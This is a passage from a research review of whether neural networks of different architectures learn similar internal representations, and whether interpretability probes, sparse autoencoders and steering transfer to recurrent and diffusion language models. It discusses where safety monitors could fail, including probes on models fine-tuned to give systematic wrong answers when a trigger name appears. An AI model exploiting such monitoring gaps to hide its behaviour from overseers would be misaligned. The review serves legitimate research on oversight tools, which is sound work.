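*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) objected that the comparison used too few captioned images. With only 1,024, the closest match to a photograph of a car may be any other car, so a vision model and a language model will agree even if they organise cars differently. With millions of images, the vision model's closest match can be a car in the same pose while the language model's is a caption about the same model of car, so the two no longer agree even though both matches are reasonable.

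The researchers tested this with the vision model DINOv2 and the 3-billion-parameter language model OpenLLaMA. They kept the same 1,024 queries and searched for neighbours in larger and larger collections.

| Captioned images to choose from | Agreement on the nearest neighbour | Agreement on the 10 nearest |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.058 | 0.135 |
| 15 million | 0.001 | 0.008 |

Agreement was stable when the number of neighbours was kept at 1% of the images in the collection. The two models therefore agree on broad groups but rarely on the closest matches within them. Other pairs of vision and language models showed the same pattern. Replacing the captions with detailed descriptions of about 500 words raised the scores, but they still fell as the collection grew.

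Agreement was much more stable between models trained on the same kind of data. Two sizes of OpenLLaMA agreed on between 59% and 62% of nearest neighbours at every collection size up to a million. Two sizes of DINOv2 agreed on 35% to 45%. Agreement was also fairly stable between DINOv2 and the vision half of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. None of these scores fell by more than half, while agreement between images and text on the nearest neighbour fell by a factor of fifty.

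These results change how we should interpret Gröger and colleagues' finding of "local" agreement, which also used 10 neighbours out of 1,024 images, or about 1%. Koepke and colleagues argue that this was really agreement on coarse categories.

*From Plato to Aristotle* replies that the fall is at least partly due to a change of scale. In a larger collection, the ten nearest neighbours are closer, so agreement depends on smaller differences. The researchers repeated the experiment with everyday scenes, increasing the collection from 256 to 16,384 photographs. The rates of decline they measured imply the following falls in agreement on the ten nearest neighbours.

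| Models compared | Fall in agreement |
|---|---|
| A vision model and a language model | about 91% |
| Two vision models | about 58% |
| Two copies of one language model, from different random weights | about 4% |
| Chance | about 98% |

I expect both sides to accept this table, since Koepke and colleagues also had a change of scale in mind. The scale explains why agreement can fall, but not why it falls much more for some pairs than for others.

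The difference matters because many safety tools depend on fine distinctions. A monitor for dangerous chemistry has to separate a request for a synthesis route from a student's question about the same compound. Two networks could group exactly the same prompts as chemistry and still arrange these two prompts differently.

Koepke and colleagues also checked whether similarity had kept rising with ability since 2024. They tested 55 language models, including recent ones stronger than any in the original study. The trend partly continued on two measures close to the models' training task, predicting text and completing everyday scenarios, but not on tests of science, mathematics, general knowledge and logic. The old trend line predicted the new models' similarity to DINOv2 less accurately than their average similarity did. This could mean that convergence has stopped, but the researchers held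 the vision side fixed, and similarity might rise further with better vision models.

They then looked for the source of the gap using ImageNet photographs and detailed captions. They ranked all pairs of images by distance in each model and correlated the rankings between models, a method called representational similarity analysis (RSA). Two vision models from different families scored about 0.82, and two from the same family about 0.95. A vision model and a language model agreed only 51% to 58% as much as two vision models did on RSA, compared with 83% to 92% on CKA. Most of what the vision and language models shared lay in the three directions of greatest variation. Adding the remaining directions lowered their correlation from 0.75 to 0.55, but barely lowered it for pairs of the same kind.

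In one result, however, agreement between image and language models within a single class, such as one breed of dog, was 77% to 85% as high as agreement between vision models. That share was higher than for the ranking as a whole. So different kinds of model share some fine structure, at least when the captions are long.

### Why untrained networks can be more alike than trained ones

*Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) challenges the idea of convergence using language models alone. The study gave 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions to 16 transformers with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. It recorded the activations at the last token of each problem, before the model wrote anything, and based its main comparisons on 14 of the models.

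Across all the problems, pairs of trained models had an average CKA of 0.612, while pairs with the same designs but random weights scored 0.864. Chance similarity between wide representations could inflate both numbers, but it can't explain the whole result. The untrained pairs also scored higher on the nearest-neighbour measure (0.592, against 0.435 for trained pairs), where the chance level is below 0.01.

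Usama and Chang conclude that much of the similarity between transformers comes from their shared design, and that training makes them less similar. If they are right, a network with a different design would have less in common with transformers than transformers have with each other.

The similarity between untrained networks may instead come from the text they process. A network with random weights scrambles its input, but random scrambling tends to preserve which inputs resemble each other. An untrained attention head also spreads its attention fairly evenly, so the last token ends up with something like an average of the words in the problem. Two untrained networks would then both place problems with many words in common close together, and a recurrent network with random weights might do the same. Comparing untrained transformers with untrained recurrent networks would help separate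 the two explanations, but Usama and Chang studied only transformers.

On either explanation, a raw CKA of 0.6 between trained models isn't evidence that they have learned the same things. But the reversal doesn't show that they have learned different things, because the score can fall when training replaces a crude similarity based on shared words with a more useful one based on meaning. It can also fall because trained transformers develop a few extremely large activations, which often dominate CKA. Two results from vision models suggest that the similarity between untrained networks isn't very useful. Bansal and colleagues got poor results when they stitched an untrained network to a trained one, and Dravid and colleagues found few matching neurons between untrained networks.

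The reversal also doesn't directly contradict the Platonic hypothesis, which concerns how similarity changes as trained models improve. Similarity could drop early in training and then rise with ability, and comparing only untrained and fully trained models wouldn't show this.

The study's other main result is that the models agree more in their earlier layers than in their later ones. Usama and Chang divided each model at the first layer where a probe could predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. Average CKA was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it, and the drop exceeded 0.40 in 89 of 91 pairs. They infer that models read problems in similar ways but reason about them differently, and that interpretability findings about early processing should therefore transfer better than findings about late reasoning.

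The size of the drop is uncertain. The study also reports a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274 unless the result depends heavily on how the layers are grouped. Late layers at the last token also prepare the first word of the answer, so models that have learned different habits, such as restating the question or answering at once, could differ there even if their reasoning is alike. The researchers didn't record activations while the models were writing out their reasoning.

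They also found that models were more alike on problems that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on problems that most got right (0.830). In mathematics the pattern was reversed, with 0.76 for hard problems and 0.89 for easy ones. They suggest this is because there are only a few correct ways to do arithmetic, but several ways to solve other problems. Similarity between models doesn't guarantee that their shared representation is accurate.

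Finally, they trained a probe on one model to predict whether it would answer correctly, and used it to predict whether another model would. The probe was right 66% of the time, but always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9% of the time. Removing the directions the probe relied on changed only 1.5% of a model's answers, or 5.5% in a larger test. A concept can therefore be readable in several models without having much effect on what they do, which matters more for steering than for detection.

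### A new architecture is the easier case

Most of this dispute is about images and text. Convergence would be much easier for a new language architecture, because it would receive the same kind of input as existing models. The eclipse problem doesn't arise when both networks receive the same sentence. So a new architecture trained on ordinary text could still develop representations close to a transformer's, even if the strong Platonic hypothesis is false.

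Comparisons within one kind of data are encouraging. In Koepke and colleagues' ImageNet experiment, six language models from several families ranked the captions within each class in nearly the same order, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. A monitor would depend on this kind of fine structure, which image and language models share less fully. The near-perfect stability between copies of one language model in the experiment with everyday scenes is also encouraging.

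But these comparisons were mostly or entirely between transformers, so they show the effect of shared data only when the architecture is also shared. Even among transformers, a change in design may have some effect. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) compared the encoder of FLAN-T5, in which each token can draw on later tokens as well as earlier ones, with three models that process text from left to right. CKA was higher among the left-to-right models than between any of them and FLAN-T5, although mutual kNN did not separate the two groups. FLAN-T5 also had a different training objective, which may explain some of the difference.

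Mamba gives the most direct evidence about a larger change in architecture. In Gabriel and colleagues' comparison, it shared nearest neighbours with transformers far more often than chance, though less often than transformers did with each other. But the researchers used at most 200 inputs at a time, so an input's nearest neighbour may be only loosely related to it, as in the caption experiment with 1,024 images. It would be useful to repeat the comparison with a million passages of text, using a Mamba and a transformer trained on the same data. The two architectures would share fine distinctions if agreement stayed nearly constant, as it did between copies of one language model, but only broad topics if agreement collapsed, as it did between images and text.

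The easier case also depends on what the new architecture learns from. A system trained mainly on video or robot sensor data would differ from today's language models in its data as well as its design. Huh and colleagues themselves noted that robotics had not yet shown as much convergence as images and text.

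## Why do networks converge, and would the causes hold for an unfamiliar architecture?

Networks probably learn similar representations mainly because they are trained on similar data with similar objectives. If so, a new architecture trained to predict ordinary text should represent much of it as today's language models do. But the comparisons so far have changed only a few things about a network at a time, and theoretical guarantees hold only in narrow cases. The prediction is therefore reasonable for an architecture that combines information across tokens in a new way, but much weaker for more drastic changes.

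### What might cause convergence

Shared data is the simplest explanation for convergence. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) tested one consequence of this explanation by measuring how closely pairs of text models agreed on the nearest neighbours of common English words, in overlapping groups of 500 words. Agreement was higher for more frequent words, and it fell roughly linearly as 1/√f increased, where f is a word's frequency. This pattern would be expected if each model's representation of a word were an estimate that improves with more examples. The pattern remained when the test used only single-token words, or only one part of speech.

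If data is the main cause, a new architecture trained on the same text should learn representations similar to those of existing ones, whatever its design, but the similarity should be weakest for concepts that are rare in the text. These probably include some that a safety monitor needs to detect, such as the steps for making a nerve agent.

Bangachev and colleagues also examined how the similarity of 435 pairs of representations varied with the models' properties. Pairs were more similar when the smaller of their two training sets was larger, and when the older of the two models had been released more recently. These properties are strongly correlated, so it is hard to tell which matters. The properties they examined did not include whether a model used attention, convolution or recurrence.

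A shared objective contributes to convergence because it determines which distinctions a network needs to make. Any model that predicts the next token well must distinguish contexts that have different continuations. This would also be true of a new architecture with the same objective. Ciernik and colleagues found that vision models clustered by training objective more than by architecture, which fits this explanation.

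Huh and colleagues' argument that networks learn which things occur together relies on both shared data and a particular training objective. Bangachev and colleagues doubt that it explains much. A network with at most 4,096 dimensions can reproduce a table of how often billions of items occur together only if the table has a very simple structure, and they know of no evidence that it has one. They also question whether the argument applies to language models, which don't normally learn by contrasting pairs.

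*Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (Cifuentes, 2026) lists three further hypotheses, all taken from Huh and colleagues. The *multitask hypothesis* is that fewer representations can support many tasks than one. If one representation in 100 suited each of two unrelated tasks, only one in 10,000 would suit both. General-purpose models should then converge more than specialised ones, whatever their design. However, the few representations that suit many tasks need not resemble each other.

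The *capacity hypothesis* is that larger networks can compute more functions, so two designs are more likely to share a good solution. If this is right, a small prototype of a new architecture could have less familiar representations than the full-size version.

The *simplicity hypothesis* is that gradient descent favours simple solutions. It is hard to apply to an unfamiliar architecture, because a solution that is simple for one network may be complicated for another. For example, a convolutional network combines neighbouring pixels from the start, while a large vision transformer needs a lot of data to learn to do so.

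Finally, networks may agree because they are built from similar parts. Usama and Chang found that transformers with random weights were more alike than trained ones. They attributed this to the shared design, though overlapping words in the inputs might also explain it. If shared parts are an important cause, similarity should fall in a new architecture without those parts.

### Identical predictions make the final layers match

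There is a precise version of the argument from a shared objective. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, considered networks that compute the probability of an output y, such as the next token, like this:

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

Here f(x) is the network's final-layer representation of the input x, and g(y) is a vector of weights for the output y. The sum runs over all outputs y′. Most language models have this form, whether f is a transformer or a recurrent network.

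Now take two possible next tokens, a and b. The sum is the same for both, so it cancels when we divide one probability by the other:

log [p(a | x) / p(b | x)] = (g(a) − g(b))·f(x)

Suppose a second network, with f′ and g′, gives exactly the same probabilities for every input. Its log-ratios must be the same too:

(g(a) − g(b))·f(x) = (g′(a) − g′(b))·f′(x)

This is one equation about the two representations. If both have M dimensions, we can collect M such equations by choosing M pairs of tokens. Let the differences g(a) − g(b) be the rows of a matrix L, and the differences for the second network be the rows of L′. Then

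L f(x) = L′ f′(x)

and, if both matrices are invertible,

f(x) = A f′(x), where A = L⁻¹L′

The matrix A doesn't depend on x, so a single linear map relates the two networks' representations of every input. Roeder and colleagues call this *linear identifiability*.

The matrices can be invertible only if there are at least M + 1 possible outputs. GPT-2 easily meets this condition, with about 50,000 tokens and a width of at most a few thousand. An image classifier with ten classes and a 512-dimensional final layer does not.

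For a safety tool, the theorem would be very convenient. A probe w on the first network gives exactly the same scores as the probe Aᵀw on the second:

w·f(x) = (Aᵀw)·f′(x)

The proof says nothing about how either network computes its final layer, so it would cover an architecture that nobody has invented yet.

The theorem covers only the final layer, though. The equations also show that f(x) equals L⁻¹ multiplied by a list of log-ratios, so the model's next-token probabilities are enough to calculate anything a linear probe can read there. A monitor that looks inside a model is most useful when it finds something the output doesn't reveal, and the theorem guarantees nothing about the earlier layers, where that information might be.

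Real networks never give exactly the same probabilities. To see whether the result holds approximately, Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. The models' final layers were much more closely related by linear maps than three earlier layers were. This evidence is encouraging but indirect, because the proof assumes networks of equal width and the four models have different widths. In a separate experiment with small image networks, linear similarity rose with the amount of training data and the number of hidden units.

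Linear identifiability may also help explain why Gabriel and colleagues' linear maps between the final layers of Mamba and transformers worked quite well, even though the models shared relatively few nearest neighbours.

### Nearly identical predictions may not be enough

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, proved that the theorem can fail badly when two networks' predictions are close but not identical. They measured closeness by *KL divergence*, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, which weights each disagreement by how likely the output is.

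Because of this weighting, disagreements about unlikely outputs barely change the KL divergence. Suppose two models are both almost certain of the same next token, but one gives some other token a probability of one in a million and the other gives it one in a billion. The KL divergence is about 0.000006, but the log-ratios differ by log 1,000, or about 6.9, and the representations depend on the log-ratios.

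Nielsen and colleagues built pairs of networks that exploit this. In each network, the inputs form one cluster per label, and each cluster points towards the weight vector for its label. The second network has the same clusters in a different order. Lengthening the weight vectors makes both networks more confident without moving the clusters. As the length increased from 3 to 18, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the average canonical correlation between the representations never rose above 0.001. Two networks can therefore both get arbitrarily close to a perfect training score even when no linear map relates their representations.

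Something similar happened when the researchers trained image classifiers that had to represent ten classes in only two dimensions. In one network, the cluster for trucks lay between cars and ships, and in another it lay between cars and horses. The two had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18), but the canonical correlation between their representations was only 0.55. Their predictions also differed, with a KL divergence of about 1.1, so the experiment shows only that equally good networks can learn different representations, which is a weaker claim than the theorem's. Two dimensions is also an extreme restriction, and in a separate test on artificial data, wider networks learned more similar representations.

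A stricter measure of closeness, which compares log-probabilities, including those of unlikely outputs, does guarantee similar representations. If two networks are within ε of each other on this measure, the dissimilarity of their representations is at most 2Mε, on a scale where 1 means no similarity. With M = 4,096, the guarantee is informative only if ε is below about 0.00012. Even the two-dimensional image classifiers weren't that close.

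Cifuentes asked a related question about *transducers*, idealised machines that receive an input, produce an output and update a hidden state at each step. Different transducers can behave identically. For example, one might alternate between outputting 0 and 1 using two states, while another does the same by cycling through four. Merging the four states in pairs gives the two-state machine, so the larger machine contains the smaller one in an inefficient form.

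Cifuentes studied whether machines with nearly the same behaviour must have nearly the same simplest form. This isn't always true of ordinary transducers, even when the behaviour is simple, but it is true of linear transducers, whose state is a vector updated by matrices, if the behaviour needs only finitely many dimensions. All the smallest machines that behave closely enough to a given one map approximately onto its simplest form, with an error proportional to the difference in behaviour. A similar result holds for machines whose state contains no information about the future beyond what past inputs and outputs reveal.

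This is more hopeful than Nielsen and colleagues' result, probably in part because a linear transducer's probabilities depend linearly on its state. In a language model's final layer, it is the logarithms of the probability ratios that depend linearly on the state, so tiny probabilities can matter a lot.

The transducer results don't depend on whether a network uses attention or recurrence. But they apply to a real network only if it contains a machine of the right kind, in close to its smallest form. Cifuentes cites experiments that partly support this for the second kind of machine, but knows of none that has found a linear transducer inside a modern model. The assumption that trained networks come close to the smallest form is also much the same as the simplicity hypothesis.

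### The same image from very different networks

Even if two networks produce exactly the same outputs, we can infer little about their earlier layers. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's position and outputs its colour, so we can view the network's outputs for all pixels as a single image, and each neuron's activations as another.

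The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by choosing the ones they liked and letting a program mutate the networks that generated them. The researchers converted this network into ordinary layers. They then gave the same architecture new random weights and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull.

The two networks produce identical-looking pictures in different ways. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. Changing a single weight can open the mouth or make the skull wink. In the network trained by gradient descent, symmetry appears only in the final layer, and changing a weight distorts the picture. Kumar and colleagues call this a *fractured entangled representation*, because the network handles one regularity in separate pieces that interfere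 with one another. Viewing the neurons in rotated coordinates didn't remove the disorder.

The case is small and artificial, as the researchers largely concede. Each network learned one picture, while a language model sees countless examples of most regularities and might combine the pieces. Kumar and colleagues give a possible example of this. GPT-3 could add up pencils and pens but failed on the same sum with chickens and ducks, whereas GPT-4 succeeded with every kind of object. They also note that modern architectures might already reduce the problem. The experiment compares breeding with gradient descent, so it doesn't show that two networks trained by gradient descent would differ this much.

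Later work suggests that architecture affects which solution gradient descent finds. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026), Do, Shah and colleagues kept the sparse wiring of a Picbreeder network but retrained its weights, and got partly orderly features. When they varied the depth of networks, the features were most orderly at a particular number of layers, which differed for each picture. They tested only simple feedforward networks. The search method also matters. In *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026), AI models replaced Picbreeder's human visitors, and the resulting skull network was less fractured than one trained by gradient descent but not as neatly organised as the original.

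Even two orderly networks may represent the same data differently. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (Lehman and Stanley, 2026) gives the example of y = |x| between −1 and 1, which a network could represent as a single V or as one piece of a repeating zigzag. Both are simple and fit the data perfectly, but they give different values outside that range.

If language models have fractured representations, refitting a probe becomes harder. A model might represent harmful intent one way in questions about chemistry and another way in questions about fraud. A probe trained only on the chemistry questions could miss harmful intent in the fraud questions, even though the model represents it in both.

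### What linear structure would explain

Bangachev and colleagues propose a more specific account of what networks have in common. They write a network's representation of an input X as

f(X) = A(Z ⊙ M) + η

Z is a list of ones and zeros that records which attributes the input has, such as "animal" or "outdoors". M lists how strongly the network represents each attribute, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. Each column of A is the direction that the network uses for one attribute, and η is noise. Only Z is the same for every network; architecture and training can affect the other terms.

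To test this, the researchers trained SAEs on 30 sets of representations from text and image models. Two models' sparse codes usually shared more nearest neighbours than their original activations did, especially when one model processed images and the other text. Most exceptions were pairs that processed the same kind of input, which is the more relevant case for a new language architecture. The largest model had 4 billion parameters.

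On this account, a new architecture would represent many of the same attributes, but along its own directions. We could then expect an SAE to find familiar features if it were trained on the new architecture, but not if it were copied from an existing one.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) also supports part of the account. It proves that if a model's features are linear in a natural sense, there is only one way to break its representations down into them. In two large text-embedding models, about 70% of the features in an SAE with roughly 4,000 entries also appeared in every larger SAE tested, up to 131,000 entries. But the theorem applies to one model at a time, so it doesn't show that two architectures have the same features.

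We can't assume that a new architecture will represent everything linearly. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) lists several counterexamples, including a GRU, an older kind of recurrent network, that encoded token position in concentric layers. The survey also notes that finding one linear feature doesn't show that another is linear. If a sentiment probe works on a new model, that is therefore only weak evidence that a deception probe will work too.

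### How different have the architectures been?

The table shows how the networks differed in the main comparisons described so far. "Mixing" is how a network combines information across tokens or parts of an image.

| Comparison | Mixing | Training data | Tokenizer | Objective | Also in common |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raghu and colleagues: ResNets and vision transformers | differed | mostly the same | none | same | residual stream |
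| Ciernik and colleagues: 64 vision models | differed | differed | none | differed | images as input |
| Thasarathan and colleagues: three vision models | same | differed | none | differed | vision transformer design |
| Huh and colleagues: image models and language models | same | differed | language models only | differed | transformer design |
| Wang and colleagues: Pythia and Mamba | differed | same | same | same | residual stream, similar size |
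| Kotama and colleagues: Pythia and RWKV | differed | largely the same | same | same | residual stream, depth and width |
| Gabriel and colleagues: Mamba and four transformers | differed | mostly differed | mostly differed | same | residual stream, similar size |
| Fu and colleagues: four language models | differed | same | same | same | residual stream, except in the LSTM |

All these networks learned by gradient descent. Even the language models that mix information across tokens in different ways were all trained to predict the next token. Ciernik and colleagues compared the most varied set of networks, but they compared only the final representations.

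Other studies use the word "architecture" even more loosely. *Beyond Language* (2026) reports strong agreement between GPT-2 and Llama "despite different architectures", but both are transformers.

If a new language model has a residual stream and learns to predict ordinary text by gradient descent, most of its features will probably still be recognisable even if it mixes information across tokens in a new way. The table supports this forecast fairly well, but the model's memory could still hold information in places that existing tools don't cover.

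### Changes beyond the evidence

Researchers have barely tested models without a residual stream. The only such language model in the table is Fu and colleagues' LSTM, where probes for a number's last digit failed until the researchers added residual connections. This result comes from the token embeddings of one small model, which may not be typical, but it gives some reason to think that residual streams help cause convergence, as well as being a convenient place to attach tools.

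A new training objective would remove another likely cause of convergence. Roeder and colleagues' theorem applies only to models that choose among outputs using the formula above, so it wouldn't cover a model that produces its next "thought" as a continuous vector. A system trained mainly to get rewards for its actions might also need to make different distinctions from one that predicts text. Results from vision models suggest that changing the objective could matter more than changing the wiring.

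New kinds of data could have a similar effect. Image and language models agree mostly on broad categories. A model trained on robot sensor data or on text written by other AI systems might differ from today's models in ways that none of these comparisons measured.

All the comparisons used networks with fixed weights, so the evidence also doesn't cover models that keep learning while people use them. Such a model could diverge from the version researchers fitted a probe on, and two copies with different users could diverge from each other. Some fine-tuned models have stayed similar enough to their originals for old probes to work, but those models had gone through only one round of further training.

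Lehman and Stanley found that the effects of further training depend on a network's internal organisation. When they repeatedly retrained small networks on one part of their input range, conventionally trained networks lost much of what they had learned about the rest. Orderly networks forgot substantially less, provided that the new examples fitted their existing organisation. A new architecture that matched a transformer at release might therefore stop matching it after further training.

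## Do the tools work when refitted on models that are not standard transformers?

The tools mostly work once researchers find the right place to attach them. Researchers have refitted tools from transformer research to recurrent models, models that write by filling in masked text, and models that repeat their layers or reason in vectors instead of words. The general method of recording activations, fitting a direction or a dictionary, and testing it needed little change. But researchers had to work out again where each model holds the information, at which step, and in what form.

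### Steering recurrent models

Paulo and colleagues ran an early test of steering on two recurrent models, each paired with a transformer of similar size. They compared Mamba-2.8B with BTLM-3B, and the 7-billion-parameter RWKV-5 with Llama 2. The first pair gives the cleaner comparison because both models were trained on the same text.

Each test question had two answers, A and B, one of which showed a particular behaviour. For example, one question was whether the model would consent to a change that made it use more slang. The researchers computed a steering vector from the activations at the answer letter, then measured how much adding the vector changed the probability of the answer that showed the behaviour.

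The largest change was about 0.15 for Mamba, on questions about survival instinct, and 0.2 for BTLM, on questions about hallucination. Steering had almost no effect on several behaviours, including sycophancy in both models. Since it also failed on BTLM, which is a transformer, Mamba's recurrence is probably not the cause. The figures somewhat overstate how well steering worked in both models, because the researchers reported the layer with the largest effect at each steering strength.

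In the larger pair of models, RWKV responded to steering less than Llama 2 on some behaviours but more predictably. Llama 2's response didn't always grow with steering strength.

### Steering through the memory

Paulo and colleagues also tried state steering, which applies the same method to the recurrent state.

Because the state persists from token to token, a single addition to it can affect everything the model writes afterwards. The researchers asked RWKV for a story about dogs and, just before the model began writing, added a vector made from the instructions "Use French" and "Write in English". The model told the story in French. They give only a handful of such stories, which don't show how often the method works.

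On the multiple-choice questions, steering the state worked about as one would hope, but combining it with ordinary steering gave only slightly more than one method alone, and less than the sum of the two. Paulo and colleagues suggest that ordinary steering already changes the state. To see why, suppose a layer computes what it writes to memory as Wh, where h is its input from the residual stream. Adding αv to h changes the write to

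W(h + αv) = Wh + αWv

The steering vector therefore enters the memory anyway, so adding a similar vector directly to the memory partly repeats the change. The researchers didn't test this explanation separately.

### Reading what a recurrent model knows

Paulo and colleagues also refitted the *tuned lens*, which shows what a model would predict if it stopped at an intermediate layer. It passes the activations at that layer through a trained linear map and then through the model's own output head:

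prediction = output head(Ah + b)

As in transformers, the predictions on Mamba and RWKV-4 improved steadily with depth and were better than those made by applying the output head without the map. But Mamba's earliest layers decoded to the current input token instead of a plausible next one. The Mamba models use the same matrix to read tokens in and to produce them, so this reflects how they encode their input rather than a prediction that the token will repeat.

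In a test more relevant to safety, the researchers fine-tuned Mamba and BTLM on 11 tasks to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it mentioned "Bob". They fitted probes on easy questions with Alice, then tested whether the probes could find the right answer to hard questions with Bob. The table shows average AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

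| How the researchers fitted the probe | Mamba | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between average activations | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.72 | 0.66 |

The probes worked at least as well on Mamba, the recurrent model, as on the transformer. But a detector for unusual activations, meant to distinguish Bob's questions from Alice's, did slightly worse on Mamba (0.76 to 0.82, depending on the probe it used) than on the transformer (0.81 to 0.85).

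The scores behind these averages vary widely by task. The first probe scored 0.98 on sentiment in Mamba but about 0.5 on modular addition and squaring. Mamba did poorly on hard modular addition even with Alice in the prompt, so it may not have known the answers. It did considerably better on squaring (AUROC 0.77), but the probe still failed there. The transformer showed the same pattern.

The probes read only the residual stream, and each prompt was a single question, so the experiment couldn't show whether the probes would miss information still held in a model's state. Hoang and colleagues' results with longer prompts suggest they might.

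### A dictionary for what the model writes to memory

State steering treats the memory as a whole. Young (2026), in *WriteSAE*, tried to break it down into separate items with a sparse autoencoder.

The main test model was Qwen3.5-0.8B, which has Gated DeltaNet layers. At each token, such a layer adds a matrix βvkᵀ to its state. This matrix is the product of a column and a row, so it is *rank-1*, meaning that all its rows are multiples of the same row. The entries of an ordinary SAE fitted on the residual stream are vectors, so none of them can replace the matrix that the layer adds.

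One could instead flatten the state into a list and fit an ordinary SAE to it. In this model the list would have 16,384 numbers, and one dictionary entry might mix several writes. WriteSAE makes each dictionary entry a rank-1 matrix prᵀ, which takes only 256 numbers to specify and has the same form as a single write.

Young fitted the dictionary by reconstructing the states that the model produced on 5,000 web passages. To test an entry, Young found a token where it was active with strength a, removed the model's own write and put the entry in its place:

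S′ = S − βvkᵀ + a·prᵀ

The model then continued running as usual, and Young used KL divergence to measure how far its output probabilities had moved. For comparison, Young repeated the test with the write deleted, and with a random entry at the same strength. Lower numbers in the table mean less disruption.

| Model and layer | Learned entry | Write deleted | Random entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, layer 1 | 2.07 | 2.82 | 3.58 |
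| Qwen3.5-0.8B, layer 9 | 0.40 | 1.09 | 2.02 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, layer 17 | 1.82 | 2.58 | 3.43 |
| Mamba-2-370M, layer 24 | 0.97 | 1.62 | 2.32 |

Using the learned entry did less damage than deletion at 92.4% of positions in Qwen and 88.1% in Mamba-2. Mamba-2 updates its memory differently from Qwen, so Young used diagonal entries in its dictionary instead of rank-1 ones.

Causing less disruption than deletion is an easy test to pass, though. In layers 1 and 17 of Qwen, the typical disruption from a learned entry was still more than 70% of that from deletion, so the entries capture something about the writes but are far from perfect substitutes.

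WriteSAE's special design made little difference in Qwen. Young fitted an ordinary SAE on the flattened state and then reduced its entries to rank-1 matrices. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, this method beat deletion 91.4% of the time, against 91.3% for WriteSAE. WriteSAE did better in Mamba-2, where it beat deletion 82.9% of the time against 76.3% for the ordinary SAE. Both methods were near chance on RWKV-7, whose writes are rank-2.

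The recipe also failed on a larger model from the same family. In the layer and head that Young tested in Qwen3.5-4B, learned entries beat deletion only 48% of the time. The dictionary reconstructed the states more accurately than the smaller model's dictionary did, so low reconstruction error does not guarantee that the entries match individual writes. Young suggests changing the training objective to reward that match directly.

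Refitting the dictionary from a different random start also left fewer than 1% of entries with a close counterpart (cosine above 0.9), although the number of entries of each broad type was stable. A researcher who found an entry for a dangerous concept couldn't count on finding the same entry in a second dictionary for the same model.

Young also tried steering with single writes. The change that a new item prᵀ in memory makes to a token's score should be roughly

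change ≈ G · (r·q) · (p·u)

G is the share of the memory that survives the forget gates until the model reads it, q is the query that reads it, and u is the direction in the head's output that raises the token's score. For eight entries in one head of the small Qwen model, the formula predicted the measured changes with a median R² of 0.98. It failed on Mamba-2 and on the larger Qwen.

Young used the formula to choose the direction of an edit, then applied it at three consecutive positions and three times the usual size. Among the 300 target words that the model had initially ranked between 100th and 1,000th, the share that appeared in the next 20 tokens rose from 33% to 100%. But the paper's totals imply that none of the 900 targets in the other three groups appeared. The same edit had no effect on Mamba-2.

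### Text that the model refines over many steps

Diffusion language models start with masked positions and fill them in over several steps, rather than writing from left to right. At each step, they predict all the missing tokens at once, keep some predictions and mask the rest again. Many of them are built from transformer layers, so researchers can still use the residual stream. According to Barez and colleagues, one reason that methods don't apply directly is that many studies measure a model's behaviour by its next token, such as "yes" or "no", while a diffusion model fills in several positions at a time.

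A researcher fitting an SAE on such a model has to choose which positions to train it on, because some hold real tokens and others hold only a mask. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) fitted separate SAEs on the two kinds of position in Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B. Both kinds of SAE yielded features that one language model could describe well enough for another to predict where they would be active. In some early layers, replacing the activations with the SAE's reconstruction even improved the model's predictions.

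The researchers then steered with individual features, adding a feature's direction at each of 30 refinement steps. In Dream they added it at every position, and in LLaDA only at positions that were still masked. They scored the results as

S = C + 0.3P

where C is the increase in how strongly the text expressed the concept and P is the relative fall in perplexity. At the deepest layer they tested, the best score was 0.38 for Dream and −0.02 for Qwen-2.5-7B, an ordinary language model of the same size.

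Much of that gap comes from the choice of layer. Qwen's best score was 0.15, at an earlier layer. At each model's best layer, C is 0.33 for Dream and 0.28 for Qwen, so the two expressed the concepts about equally strongly. Most of the remaining difference is in perplexity.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues also tested whether SAEs fitted on the base version of Dream still worked after the developers had trained it to follow instructions. The SAEs still worked at every layer tested except the deepest, where they distorted the model's predictions much more than newly fitted SAEs did. Steering in Dream worked best at that layer, so refitting may matter most there.

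### When to steer

Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026), in *Steering Without Breaking*, found that steering equally at every step wastes effort and damages the text. They used SAEs to track features for topic, sentiment and style as four diffusion models wrote. In MDLM, a small model, topic features reached half of their total growth after 2% of the steps, while sentiment features took 23%. In Dream, all the growth came in the last quarter of the steps. The researchers think this is because Dream began as a model that wrote from left to right.

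They divided the steps into blocks and steered hardest when the relevant features were growing fastest:

strength in a block ∝ feature growth in that block / largest growth in any block

The table compares this with steering at the same strength throughout. Each cell gives a classifier's average confidence that the text had the intended attribute, followed by a language model's 1-to-5 rating of the text's fluency.

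| Model | No steering | Constant steering | Timed steering |
|---|---|---|---|
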